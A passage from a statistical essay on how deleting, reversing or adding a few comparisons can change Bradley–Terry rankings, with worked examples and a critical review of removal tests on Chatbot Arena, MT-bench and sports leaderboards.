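Here a sets the location, b the scale, and ξ how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. The Fréchet distribution applies when the set has a fixed size and either x or the residuals have heavy tails, as household profits do. Very large influence is then fairly likely even if nothing is wrong. The Gumbel distribution, which has a much thinner tail, applies when neither x nor the residuals have heavy tails, or when the set grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks to zero. The usual removal test deletes a fixed share α, which doesn't shrink, so using the Gumbel limit for it relies on α being small.

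To estimate a and b, they set the suspect observations aside, divide the rest into M blocks, and fit the chosen distribution to the largest influence in each block (the *block maxima*). A block tends to have a smaller maximum than the full sample, so in the Gumbel case they add b·log M to the location. The p-value is the probability of a maximum at least as large as the one observed.

Nunn and Puga (2012) found that rugged terrain, which generally goes with lower incomes, goes with higher incomes in Africa, a pattern known as the "blessing of bad geography". Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021) showed that this finding lost statistical significance when they removed two countries, the Seychelles and any one of Rwanda, Lesotho, Eswatini or the Comoros. They had no way to tell whether it was abnormal for two countries to have so much influence.

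Konrad and Kuschnig found that the Seychelles had excessive influence alone, with a p-value below 0.001, and also when paired with Rwanda, Eswatini or the Comoros, but not when paired with Lesotho. The Seychelles and Lesotho together change the estimate by 0.046, and the fitted Gumbel distribution has a location of 0.036 and a scale of 0.007. These rounded values give a p-value of about 0.21, and they report 0.216 from the unrounded figures. They conclude that the results call the African exception into question and support an earlier suspicion that country size confounds it.

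Removing a set of data points can overturn a conclusion even if the set's influence isn't excessive, and a set with excessive influence can leave the conclusion intact. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 turned a significant negative coefficient into a significant positive one, but the test classed this as normal variation. Removing a different set of 17 students only halved the coefficient, yet their influence was excessive (p = 0.019). The 77 would matter more to someone deciding whether to act on the coefficient's sign.

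The test is more useful for finding data that need checking. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, one bird's data obscured a clear relation between head length and lower-leg length. Someone had probably entered its two measurements in the wrong columns.

The theory covers only least squares, with or without a penalty on large coefficients. Konrad and Kuschnig write that extending it to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression and therefore Bradley–Terry, would need further work. An evaluator who finds a flipping set in a preference ranking can't yet use their theory to calculate whether the set's influence is excessive.

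### What a fragile result means

Researchers disagree about how much to doubt a finding that can be overturned by removing a small share of the data. Delabie and Goplerud (2025), in *Assessing Robustness of Post-Estimation Quantities of Interest*, brought the test to political science. They take a considerable change after removing 0.5–1% of the data as a sign that a result is not robust, and they connect this with whether the result would hold outside the study. Freund and Hopkins argue that if a sample differs from its population by a few percent and this difference produces a false finding, the sample will contain a small, highly influential set of data points. Looking for such sets could therefore help detect false discoveries.

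Konrad and Kuschnig regard influential sets as a natural feature of data, and would exclude even an excessively influential one only if it reflects measurement error or irrelevant outliers. Freund and Hopkins's argument also doesn't hold in reverse. Some false findings leave a small influential set, but so do true ones when the signal is weak relative to the noise, as in the noisiest of Broderick and colleagues' simulations. A failed removal test is therefore weak evidence that a finding is false, and better evidence that it could come out differently in a slightly different population.

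Broderick and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They advise researchers to interpret a fragile result more narrowly, keep the full-sample estimate, report the removal test beside the standard error and look at the influential observations.

They also question whether an average is always what a policymaker wants. An average suits a farmer, who cares about the total harvest even if one plant produced all of it. But a loan programme that raises average profit by making one person rich and everyone else destitute has arguably failed. Whether the one Mexican household should determine the result therefore depends partly on what the average is for.

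Shiffman and colleagues give similar advice, with an example of a narrower interpretation. Some of the gene sets that dropped out of the top ten match the known functions of particular kinds of goblet cell. Ulcerative colitis may therefore change the mix of cells in the gut as well as what each cell does. The original finding would still hold for the tissue as a whole but would describe individual cells poorly.

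### From household profits to preferences

A household's profit can be almost any size, but a comparison can only be a win, a loss or a tie. If we code a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the residual (the outcome minus the fitted probability) always lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier contest of 5,200 wins to 4,800, no single comparison accounts for more than about 0.01% of the variance of the score gap, compared with 71% for the Mexican household. So when a handful of votes changes the leader on a large leaderboard, a near tie is a more likely explanation than an outlier.

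Bounded outcomes don't make a result robust, though. All seven health measures in Oregon were bounded: four were yes-or-no answers and three were counts of days out of 30. Removing 0.3% to 1.2% of the data still reversed the signs of the estimated effects. A preference ranking with a weak signal can fail in the same way if its order depends on many ordinary judgements that happen to favour the leader.

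The bound also has a drawback for safety, because an answer that could help someone kill thousands of people counts as one loss, the same as an answer that is slightly too casual about a minor risk. One disastrous answer can't dominate the ranking the way one household dominated the Mexican trial, even when the developer would want it to.

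## How much one comparison moves a Bradley–Terry ranking

Some comparisons move a ranking much more than others. In the example below, deleting one of the leader's wins narrows its lead ten times as much as deleting another. The effect depends on how surprising the result was and on which models have been compared with each other.

### The influence score for a score gap

The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression whose predictors only record which two models were compared. Huang and colleagues write each comparison as a row x with +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for every other model. The outcome y is 1 if the first model wins and 0 if it loses. Multiplying x by the scores gives the first model's score minus the second's, which determines p, the fitted probability that the first model wins.

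The general formula for an influence score was −H⁻¹G. Here the log-likelihood of one comparison is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its slope is G = x(y − p), and the derivative of that slope is −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Summing the derivatives over all comparisons gives H = −XᵀVX, where X stacks the rows and V is a diagonal matrix holding each comparison's p(1 − p). The two minus signs cancel, which leaves

influence on the scores = (XᵀVX)⁻¹ x (y − p)

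The matrix has an inverse only if the analyst fixes one score, say at zero, and drops its column. The result is a list with one number for each remaining score. The comparison's influence on the gap between models *i* and *j* is the *i*th number minus the *j*th, and deleting the comparison changes the gap by about the negative of that difference.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) gives the same formula. Equation 18 in Huang and colleagues' appendix has an extra factor of p(1 − p), but the flips they report don't depend on it, because they confirmed each one by refitting the model.

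### Three models

Suppose models A, B and C are compared 100 times per pair, with no ties. A beats B 51 to 49, and A and B each beat C 90 to 10. The fitted Bradley–Terry score for A is 0.034 higher than for B. The comparisons between A and B alone would give a gap of ln(51/49), or 0.040, but their identical records against C pull their scores together.

With C's score fixed at zero, only A and B have columns in X. The value of p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for each meeting between A and B and about 0.09 for each meeting with C. Over 100 meetings per pair, these values add up to about 25 for A and B and about 9 for each pair that includes C. XᵀVX therefore has 34 on the diagonal and −25 off it, and its inverse has 34/531 on the diagonal and 25/531 off it.

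For a comparison between A and B, the row is (1, −1). Multiplying it by the inverse gives 9/531 for A and −9/531 for B, a difference of 18/531, or 0.034. For a comparison of either model with C, the difference is half as large, 0.017. This difference is the comparison's multiplier. The influence score is the multiplier times the surprise, the distance between the actual outcome and the fitted probability.

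| Deleted comparison | Multiplier | Surprise | Fall in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.034 | 0.49 | 0.017 |
| C beats B | 0.017 | 0.90 | 0.015 |
| A beats C | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Together, A's ninety wins over C push its score up exactly as much as its ten losses to C push it down, so each loss has as much effect as nine wins.

The standard error of the gap is 0.184, so A's lead is well within sampling error. Deleting two of A's wins over B leaves each with 49 wins over the other and the same record against C, so they tie exactly. Deleting a third puts B ahead. Refitting after every possible kind of two-comparison deletion never reverses their order, so the smallest set of deletions that does has three comparisons, or 1% of the data.

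Now multiply every count by 400, so that A beats B 20,400 to 19,600. The gap is still 0.034, but the standard error is 20 times smaller, and A leads by about 3.7 standard errors. Most analysts would call that a secure lead. Yet deleting 801 of A's wins over B reverses it, and 801 is only 0.67% of the 120,000 comparisons. (The influence scores imply 814.)

Those 801 wins are 2% of the direct meetings between A and B, the same share that would have to be removed if C were absent. The 80,000 comparisons with C increase the total without making A's lead harder to reverse. With ten models that all meet equally often, the two leaders' direct meetings are one forty-fifth of the data. If the leaders did equally well against everyone else, removing about 0.04% of all comparisons would reverse a 51%-to-49% lead between them. Removal fractions therefore can't be compared directly between evaluations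 with different numbers of models.

### Why direct meetings and upsets count most

An electrical analogy explains where the multipliers come from. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the models as points in a circuit, with a wire between any two that have been compared. The wire's conductance, which measures how easily current flows, is the number of comparisons times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one model beats the other. For large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two models' scores is the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole circuit.

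If one unit of current enters at A and leaves at B, the voltage difference between any two models is the multiplier for a comparison between them. Han and colleagues note that no voltage difference in such a circuit exceeds the one between A and B. A direct comparison between the leaders therefore always has the largest multiplier, though its surprise is only about a half if they are evenly matched.

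In an evenly paired dataset, the other models sit about halfway between the two leaders in voltage, so a comparison between a leader and a weak model has about half the largest multiplier. But if the leader loses, the surprise is close to 1, and the product is nearly the same as for a direct comparison between the leaders, where the surprise is about one half. The two votes that decide first place in Chatbot Arena were both upsets of this kind. When the leader wins as expected, the surprise is close to zero, so a thousand wins over an obviously unsafe model do little to establish which of two leading candidates is safer.

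If the comparisons are treated as an electrical network with the two leading models as its terminals, a comparison between two models that are both near the halfway voltage has almost no influence on the gap between the leaders' scores. This is consistent with what Huang and colleagues found for several changes in Chatbot Arena's ranking. Every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places, and none was a tie.

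A tie counts as half a win, so y is 0.5. A tie between two evenly matched leaders has no surprise and no influence. A tie between B and C is a mild upset, with a surprise of 0.4, and deleting one would narrow A's lead by about 0.007, four times as much as deleting an A-over-C win. If the software enters each comparison as two rows, one for each model, the analyst has to add the two rows' influence scores and delete both rows together, as Oyarhoseini and colleagues do.

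The circuit also gives a quick estimate of how many deletions a lead can withstand. The surprise is always less than 1, and no multiplier exceeds the variance of the gap, so every influence score is smaller than that variance. For a gap g with standard error s, the estimate based on influence scores is therefore never below g/s² deletions. If the leaders are evenly matched and have met often, it is about 2g/s², or 800 in the larger example. An evaluator can calculate this approximation from the published gap and standard error.

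### Sparse and uneven pairing

For a given gap, the larger the resistance between the leaders, the fewer deletions it takes to reverse their order. The resistance depends on which models were compared with each other as well as on the total number of comparisons. The table shows three ways to divide 300 comparisons among the same three models, assuming that A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other and each beats C 90% of the time. The last three columns give influence-score estimates of how far one deletion moves the gap.

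| Meetings: A–B, A–C, B–C | Standard error of the gap | A beats B | C beats B | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.184 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 0, 150, 150 | 0.385 | none | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| 10, 280, 10 | 0.545 | 0.148 | 0.258 | 0.001 |

In the second design A and B are never compared directly, so the model estimates the gap between their scores from their comparisons with C, and the variances of the estimated A–C and B–C gaps add up. One upset moves the A–B gap more than four times as much as it did with even pairing.

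In the third design, B is a newcomer with 20 comparisons, while A and C have 290 each. Almost all the voltage difference lies between B and the other two, so B's single loss to C has nearly the largest multiplier. It also has a surprise of 0.9. The loss therefore counts for more than a direct meeting, and 17 times as much as the same loss under even pairing. A developer who compares a new model with a long-tested one could easily end up in this position.

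More data on the older model would hardly help. Han and colleagues prove that if no pair is compared more than once and the network is well connected, the resistance is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of comparisons for the two models and each comparison counts as one unit of conductance. The model with fewer comparisons accounts for most of that sum.

Influence can also concentrate in the comparisons that connect two groups of models. *Win-Loss Models*, a course text on sports analytics, gives the example of conference play, where teams mostly play others in their own conference and the few games between conferences have an outsized effect. Suppose only ten comparisons connect two groups of AI models, all between the same evenly matched pair. Their total conductance is 2.5, so the multiplier is 0.4, and deleting any one of them shifts the gap between the groups by about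 0.2, even if thousands of comparisons are added within each group.

If the two leaders are in different groups, deleting a comparison that involves neither of them could reverse their order. A test that removes only the leaders' own comparisons could miss this. Huang and colleagues found that every deleted vote involved one of the affected models, but that need not hold in other datasets.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, used real votes from Arena to test how the choice of pairings affects model scores. They took the 30 models with the most comparisons and drew two kinds of sample, each with the same number of comparisons for every model. Both started from the same kind of random network. One then added comparisons only within fixed groups of three, while the other kept pairing all 30 models at random.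 Across 200 trials, random pairing gave scores closer to reference scores fitted to a separate fifth of the votes.

They summarise each network by its algebraic connectivity, which is low when only a few links connect large parts of the network. With 1,650 comparisons in each sample, the median connectivity was 8 for the grouped design and 95 for random pairing. If each comparison again counts as one unit of conductance, the resistance between any two models is at most 2 divided by the connectivity. At the median values, that limit is about 0.25 for the grouped design and 0.02 for random pairing.

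*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the total number of comparisons was held fixed but spread over fewer pairs of models. With just enough pairs to connect every model (4.4% of all pairs), the ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the one from the full design, and the correlation rose above 0.8 with somewhat more pairs. Neither experiment deleted the most damaging comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about removal. They are still relevant because high resistance makes a score gap both imprecise and easy to move.

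### When a model has no finite score

Deletions can also leave a model without a finite score. Suppose a fourth model, D, has been compared only with C, winning nine times and losing once. Its score is ln 9, or 2.2, above C's. Deleting the loss would leave D unbeaten. A higher score would then always make its nine wins more probable, so the likelihood would have no maximum at any finite score, and D would rank above A on the basis of nine comparisons. The influence score of the loss implies that deleting it would raise D's score by only 1, to 3.2.

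If a model has one loss and no ties, deleting that loss moves it to first place, however weak its opponents are. Likewise, deleting a model's only win makes its score fall without limit. If all of a model's comparisons with the others are deleted, any score fits equally well, because the remaining data contain no information about how it compares with them.

As Fang and colleagues explain, Ford proved in 1957 that the scores are finite and unique if and only if, however the models are divided into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. A dataset can fail this condition even if a chain of comparisons connects every model. If the evaluator counts a tie as a win for each side, one tie between the groups satisfies the condition for that division.

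When Huang and colleagues tested tennis rankings, they kept only players with at least 20 matches, so that a small deletion could not remove a player's entire record.

Another remedy is to penalise large scores, which keeps every score finite. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) does this because it compares answers along a tree, a network with just enough links to connect them all. With only one judgement per link, no finite set of scores would fit the judgements best without the penalty.

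The order can then depend on the penalty's strength. For example, we can fix C's score at zero, subtract λθ²/2 from the log-likelihood for each other model, and use only A's and D's records against C. With λ = 1, A's 90 wins and 10 losses give it a score of 1.99 and D's nine wins give it 1.56, so A leads. With λ = 0.1, A has 2.17 and D has 3.28, so D leads. An evaluator who uses a penalty should therefore choose its strength before looking at the ranking and use the same strength in every refit.

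## Removal tests on public language-model leaderboards

Huang and colleagues ran the removal test on seven rankings of AI models and two from sport. Deleting less than 0.3% of the comparisons was enough to change the leader in six of the nine. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later repeated seven of these tests and tried adding votes, reversing votes and removing whole models. They too found most of the rankings fragile, though their counts often differ from the earlier ones.

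### How the search works

Huang and colleagues test whether a leading group can change by checking pairs with one model inside the group and one outside it. They start with the pair whose scores are closest, delete the αN comparisons that do most to keep the higher model ahead, including any between other models, and refit. If the two models change places, they stop. Otherwise, they move on to the next-closest pair. Checking the top five models in a dataset of about 50,000 comparisons took less than three minutes on a laptop.

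The software can also use the one-step Newton approximation, a more accurate score based on Pregibon's work. It divides each influence score by 1 − h, where h is p(1 − p) times the resistance between the two models compared. For a direct comparison of the leaders in the earlier three-model example, h is less than 0.01, so the correction barely changes the score. If only ten comparisons between evenly matched models connect two groups, h is 0.1 for each comparison and the corrected score is 11% larger.

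Testing the closest pair first saves time, but the closest rival isn't always the easiest to move up. Huang and colleagues changed the top three in Chatbot Arena by deleting 29 losses by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they list as sixth. This moved it past GPT-4-0314, which had been third. An evaluator who tests only the leader against the runner-up could miss a flipping set like this one. Huang and colleagues also list Mistral-Medium as sixth, so at least one of the two positions must be wrong.

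### Nine rankings

The table gives the smallest number of deletions that Huang and colleagues found for each ranking. In all nine cases the leader changed when they refitted the scores.

| Ranking | Comparisons | Deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
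| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,069 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, model judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Chatbot Arena's offshoots include Vision Arena for questions about images, WebDev Arena for web development and Search Arena for models that search the web. MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up. Its 58 human judges were experts, mostly graduate students. The basketball data cover 50 teams, and the tennis data cover matches between ten leading players from 2020 to 2024.

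The basketball total probably counts each game twice, once for each team. Fourteen of the 17 deleted rows form pairs with consecutive row numbers, so the 17 rows may come from only ten games.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, a set of conference slides by Huang, Shen and colleagues, cites a rule of thumb from economics research that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. Six of the nine rankings fail by that standard. But a leaderboard with many models can hardly pass. If 64 models are compared equally often, each takes part in about 3% of the comparisons, so 1% of the data is about a third of the leader's record. Deleting that many wins from a leader that had won 75% of its comparisons would lower its win rate to 63%. The 1% rule suits an economics study with one treatment and one outcome better than it suits a leaderboard.

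### The two votes that decide first place

In both of the deleted Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview, an OpenAI model, lost to a much weaker open model. In one, a visitor asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, which was shorter and broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a computer science student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. That list was mostly AI applications with no particular connection to C++.

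Huang and colleagues asked a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to compare each pair of answers. It favoured GPT-4-0125-preview both times and rated the differences 4.5 and 5 on a scale where 5 means one answer is clearly better. They always showed it GPT-4's answer first, which could have biased the result, but the faults in the other answers are easy to see. Broderick, a co-author, suggests in MIT News' *Study* that people who voted for those answers may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

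Influence scores favour upsets, so it isn't surprising that both votes look like mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the names of the two models and the result, so deleting any other loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13B would have had the same effect as deleting the one about Python. Even if these two voters misjudged the answers, an auditor couldn't settle which model deserves first place without knowing how many of the other upsets were mistakes, including those that hurt the other leading model.

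Huang and colleagues say that the deletion moved first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, an older version of the same model, and The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* repeats this. That order can't be right, because both deleted votes were losses for GPT-4-0125-preview, and deleting a model's loss never lowers its score relative to any other model's. GPT-4-1106-preview must have led on the full data, and GPT-4-0125-preview must have overtaken it after the deletion. Another passage in the paper's appendix does list GPT-4-1106-preview as first.

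The mix-up probably comes from an earlier draft, in which Huang and colleagues discarded ties. That left 39,716 comparisons, with GPT-4-0125-preview in first place. They changed the leader by deleting nine of its wins over GPT-4-1106-preview, so their description of which model overtook the other was correct for that analysis. In the final version they kept that description but counted ties, which seems to have put GPT-4-1106-preview first. If so, the rule for counting ties can change which model ranks first even when no votes are deleted.

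The same change explains two conflicting figures for MT-bench. The draft reports 83 deletions out of 2,575 comparisons without ties, and the final version reports 92 out of 3,355 with ties. MIT News gives the newer result for Chatbot Arena beside the older one for MT-bench. With more than two models, ties can change the number of deletions, because a tie with a weak opponent counts against a strong model.

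The two leading models were nearly tied, so Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the fragility comes from that one close contest. They removed every comparison involving GPT-4-1106-preview, which left GPT-4-0125-preview facing weaker rivals. Changing the leader then took 38 deletions instead of two. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. (They describe GPT-4-1106-preview as the runner-up here. It was probably the leader, but with such a small gap it makes little difference which of the two they took out.)

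They give these results as 0.07% and 0.1% of the original 57,477 votes, which slightly understates the shares because the removed models' votes were no longer in the data. The near tie explains why two deletions were enough, but not why 63 were enough after the closest rivals were removed. Much of the remaining fragility comes from spreading the votes over 64 models, which form 2,016 possible pairs with an average of only 29 votes each.

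### Why MT-bench is harder to overturn

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because experts judged it and its questions were designed to separate the models. Both explanations are plausible, since an expert is less likely to prefer a bad answer by mistake, and a difficult mathematics question should produce fewer close calls than a casual request. MT-bench does have fewer ties, at about 23% of the human judgements against 31% in Chatbot Arena.

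Other rows of the table suggest that expert judges are less important. When a model judges MT-bench instead of experts, changing the leader still requires removing 1.7% of the comparisons, about 90 times the share for the model-judged version of Chatbot Arena. The two sports have no judges or prompts of this kind, yet their shares differ almost as much as those of MT-bench and Chatbot Arena. Tennis, with ten players, is close to MT-bench, while basketball, with 50 teams, is close to Chatbot Arena.

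The number of competitors could explain most of this. MT-bench compares only six models, so it has 15 possible pairs, with an average of 224 comparisons each. We can estimate how much that matters from the draft's figure for how often the leader beat the runner-up.

| | MT-bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of wins over the runner-up | 62.75% | 55.17% |
| Share of their meetings to delete, by the two-model rule | 25.5% | 10.3% |
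| Their meetings as a share of all data, if pairing is even | 1/15 | 1/2,016 |
| Predicted removal fraction | 1.7% | 0.005% |
| Removal fraction found | 3.2% | 0.023% |

The prediction is that MT-bench should be about 330 times as hard to overturn as Chatbot Arena, and the measured ratio is about 140. The number of models and the leader's margin therefore more than account for the difference. The number of models contributes a factor of 134 to the prediction, and the wider margin a factor of only 2.5. Good judges and good questions may well have widened that margin, but on this estimate they were not the main reason MT-bench was harder to overturn.

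The estimate is rough because it assumes that every pair of models was compared equally often and that the two leading models did equally well against all other models. GPT-4-1106-preview appeared in more Chatbot Arena comparisons than any other model, which probably helps explain why the measured fraction there is higher than predicted. Isolating the effect of expertise would require experts and volunteers to judge the same answers from the same models, which neither study did.

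A safety evaluation that compares only two or three candidate models has few pairs to cover. Changing its ranking should therefore require deleting a larger share of the data than on a public leaderboard with the same margin, even with ordinary judges.

### Human and model judges

Chatbot Arena and MT-bench each have one version judged by people and another judged by a language model. Huang and colleagues concluded that neither kind of judging produces consistently more fragile rankings. For Chatbot Arena, they tested groups of top-ranked models, in five sizes. The draft of their paper excluded ties, and the final version included them. The table shows how many deletions changed each group.

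| Leading group | Human, with ties | Model, with ties | Human, without ties | Model, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Top 3 | 29 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

First place is more fragile in the human-judged ranking than in the model-judged one when ties count, but less fragile when they don't. On MT-bench, the model-judged ranking is more fragile either way. The number of deletions needed to change the top group doesn't rise or fall steadily with the group's size. Changing the top three takes far more deletions than changing the top ten, presumably because the third model has a larger lead over the models below it than the tenth does.

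These counts are also weak evidence of which judge is more accurate. They depend mainly on how close the scores are at the edge of the leading group, and human and model judges can produce different gaps there. If a judge model always preferred the longer answer, a model that always wrote more would get a large lead. That ranking would be very hard to overturn by deleting comparisons, but it would not measure safety. Huang and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 agreed with MT-bench's experts more than 80% of the time. That agreement rate is better evidence of judging quality than any removal count.

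### Reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the same influence scores, with the one-step Newton correction where it applies. They tried deleting one comparison for every relevant pair of models, then two, and so on, refitting after each attempt, until the leader changed or they had deleted 5% of the data. They then did the same with *flips*, which turn a win for one model into a win for the other.

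Deleting a comparison moves the score gap by its multiplier times the surprise, but reversing it moves the gap by the whole multiplier, because the outcome changes from 1 to 0. Between evenly matched models the surprise is one half, so one reversal moves the gap as much as two deletions. For a big upset the surprise is nearly 1, so reversing the comparison moves the gap only slightly more than deleting it.

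| Ranking | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Men's tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 |

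The two studies agree on three datasets and disagree on four. Both describe the same data sources and treatment of ties, and neither explains the differences. Small differences in how they prepared the files could be responsible. If they did fit the same data, the smaller count is better.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues call their figures the minimum number of actions, but they are only the smallest numbers that their search found, and the search appears to have missed smaller sets. Turning a loss into a win helps a model more than deleting the loss does, so reversing the two Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues deleted should also change the leader. Yet the smallest number of reversals that Oyarhoseini and colleagues report is three. In WebDev Arena they needed 15 deletions for each reversal, compared with between 1.5 and 2 in the other six datasets. With the earlier count of 18 deletions,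 the WebDev Arena ratio would be 1.5, in line with the others.

The researchers also added comparisons. In the mildest version, they chose which two models to compare and gave the win to the one that already had the higher score. Nine such additions changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. So when two models are almost tied, whoever chooses which pairs to compare can influence which one ranks first without influencing any judge.

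For MT-bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, they report that no additions within the 5% budget changed the leader, even when they also chose the outcomes. This can't be a real limit on what adding comparisons can do. If 25 reversals change the leader of Vision Arena, adding about 50 wins for the challenger over the leader should also change it, and the budget allowed almost 1,500 additions. They may have added each possible result only once, which would leave few options in a dataset with few models. I would not treat those entries as evidence that the rankings are robust.

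### The rest of the ranking

A few votes can decide first place and leave the rest of the ranking almost unchanged. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers used a smooth approximation of τ to calculate influence scores, then picked the votes whose deletion or reversal would lower τ most. In Chatbot Arena, deleting 30 targeted votes reduced τ to about 0.994, and reversing 30 reduced it to about 0.985. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, of which about six changed order after the deletions and about fifteen after the reversals. In the tennis data, where 30 matches are more than a tenth of the total, reversing 30 results brought τ close to zero.

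They also average three measures into a single robustness score for each dataset. The scores are nearly equal, 0.662 for MT-bench and 0.656 for Chatbot Arena, even though first place changes much more easily in one dataset than in the other. The average hides this difference because two of the three measures describe the whole ranking and are close to 1 for both datasets. Someone choosing one model to release should look at the first-place result on its own.

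Removing a whole model is a much larger change. For each dataset, Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every comparison involving the model, team or player whose removal they expected to disturb the order most. In Chatbot Arena, this removed 6.2% of the votes, and 28 of the remaining models changed position, one by ten places. In MT-bench, it removed 30.3% of the comparisons, but the other five models stayed in the same order. Removing competitors with more comparisons tended to have more effect, although the correlation was moderate (0.41).

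Public leaderboards often retire models. The Decoder, reporting on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, writes that Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation. Deactivating a model stops it from collecting new votes, but the platform must also drop the model's old votes to produce the effect that Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated. A developer who retires an outdated baseline from a safety evaluation must likewise decide whether to keep its comparisons, and dropping them could change the order of the remaining models.

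### Old votes and current leaderboards

Both studies used historical votes. The top two models in the Chatbot Arena dataset date from November 2023 and January 2024, and few people choosing a model today would consider either. The results don't show how many votes would have to be removed to change Arena's current leader, because that depends on the current score gaps and pairings.

The method still applies because Arena still ranks models with Bradley–Terry scores, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a paper on vote manipulation. But published removal tests have not kept up with Arena. Huang and colleagues' abstract for a 2026 keynote at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives the two-vote result as its example from AI.

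Leaderboard developers do run milder removal checks. *DashArena* (2026), for example, ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, using 3,325 preferences from a judge model. Removing one topic at a time never moved any model by more than two places, and the lowest τ was 0.857, which corresponds to two reversed pairs out of 28. This check helps show whether one topic drives the ranking, but it doesn't test the removal of the most damaging set of comparisons, which could come from several topics.

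*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it uses do not identify voters, and that one person may have cast several votes. An outside auditor with those data can therefore test how the ranking changes when individual votes are removed, but not when all of one person's votes are removed. Whoever runs a private safety evaluation should know which judge made each comparison, and could run both tests.

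The Decoder's article on the removal study includes no response from Arena. Arena did respond to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticised private testing and unequal access to data. The Decoder quotes Arena's statement, which defended the rankings as reflecting "millions of fresh, real human preferences". Fresh votes make first place harder to overturn only if they change the gap between the leading models or the mix of pairings.

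## What random deletion and confidence intervals show instead

The two leading models in Chatbot Arena were so nearly tied that deleting two votes changes which one ranks first. An ordinary confidence interval would have shown the near-tie without any removal test, and a careful statistician would not have named a winner. But a confidence interval can't replace the removal test in datasets so large that even a tiny preference is statistically significant.

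### From standard errors to removals

Suppose two models meet N times without ties, and the leader wins d more comparisons than its rival. Reversing their order takes d + 1 removals. If the models were really equal, each comparison would be as likely to add 1 to the lead as to subtract 1, so the lead would have a standard deviation of √N. Let z = d/√N be the lead in standard errors. Then

removals needed ≈ z√N, which is a fraction z/√N of the data.

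| Wins | Lead in standard errors | Removals that reverse it | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20 | 1.4 | 11 | 22% |
| 520 to 480 | 1.3 | 41 | 4.1% |
| 547 to 453 | 3.0 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 5,150 to 4,850 | 3.0 | 301 | 3.0% |
| 501,500 to 498,500 | 3.0 | 3,001 | 0.3% |

The last three leads are equally significant, with a p-value of about 0.003, but the share of comparisons that must be removed to reverse them falls from 9.5% to 0.3%. This is because a weaker preference can reach the same significance in a larger dataset. Judges chose the leader 54.7% of the time in the smallest of the three datasets and 50.15% in the largest. This is the two-model case of Broderick and colleagues' general result about large samples.

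In the top row, by contrast, reversing the 30 to 20 result requires removing more than a fifth of the data, but two equal models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A small safety evaluation can therefore easily pass a removal test even if its result is due to chance.

The formula also covers changes in significance. Making a lead non-significant takes about (z − 1.96)√N removals, and giving the other model a significant lead takes about (z + 1.96)√N. For the earlier contest of 5,200 wins to 4,800, z is 4, so the formulas predict 204 and 596 removals, close to the exact counts of 207 and 591. A lead of two standard errors in a million comparisons stops being significant after about 40 removals, or 0.004% of the data, mostly because it was barely above the 1.96 threshold to begin with.

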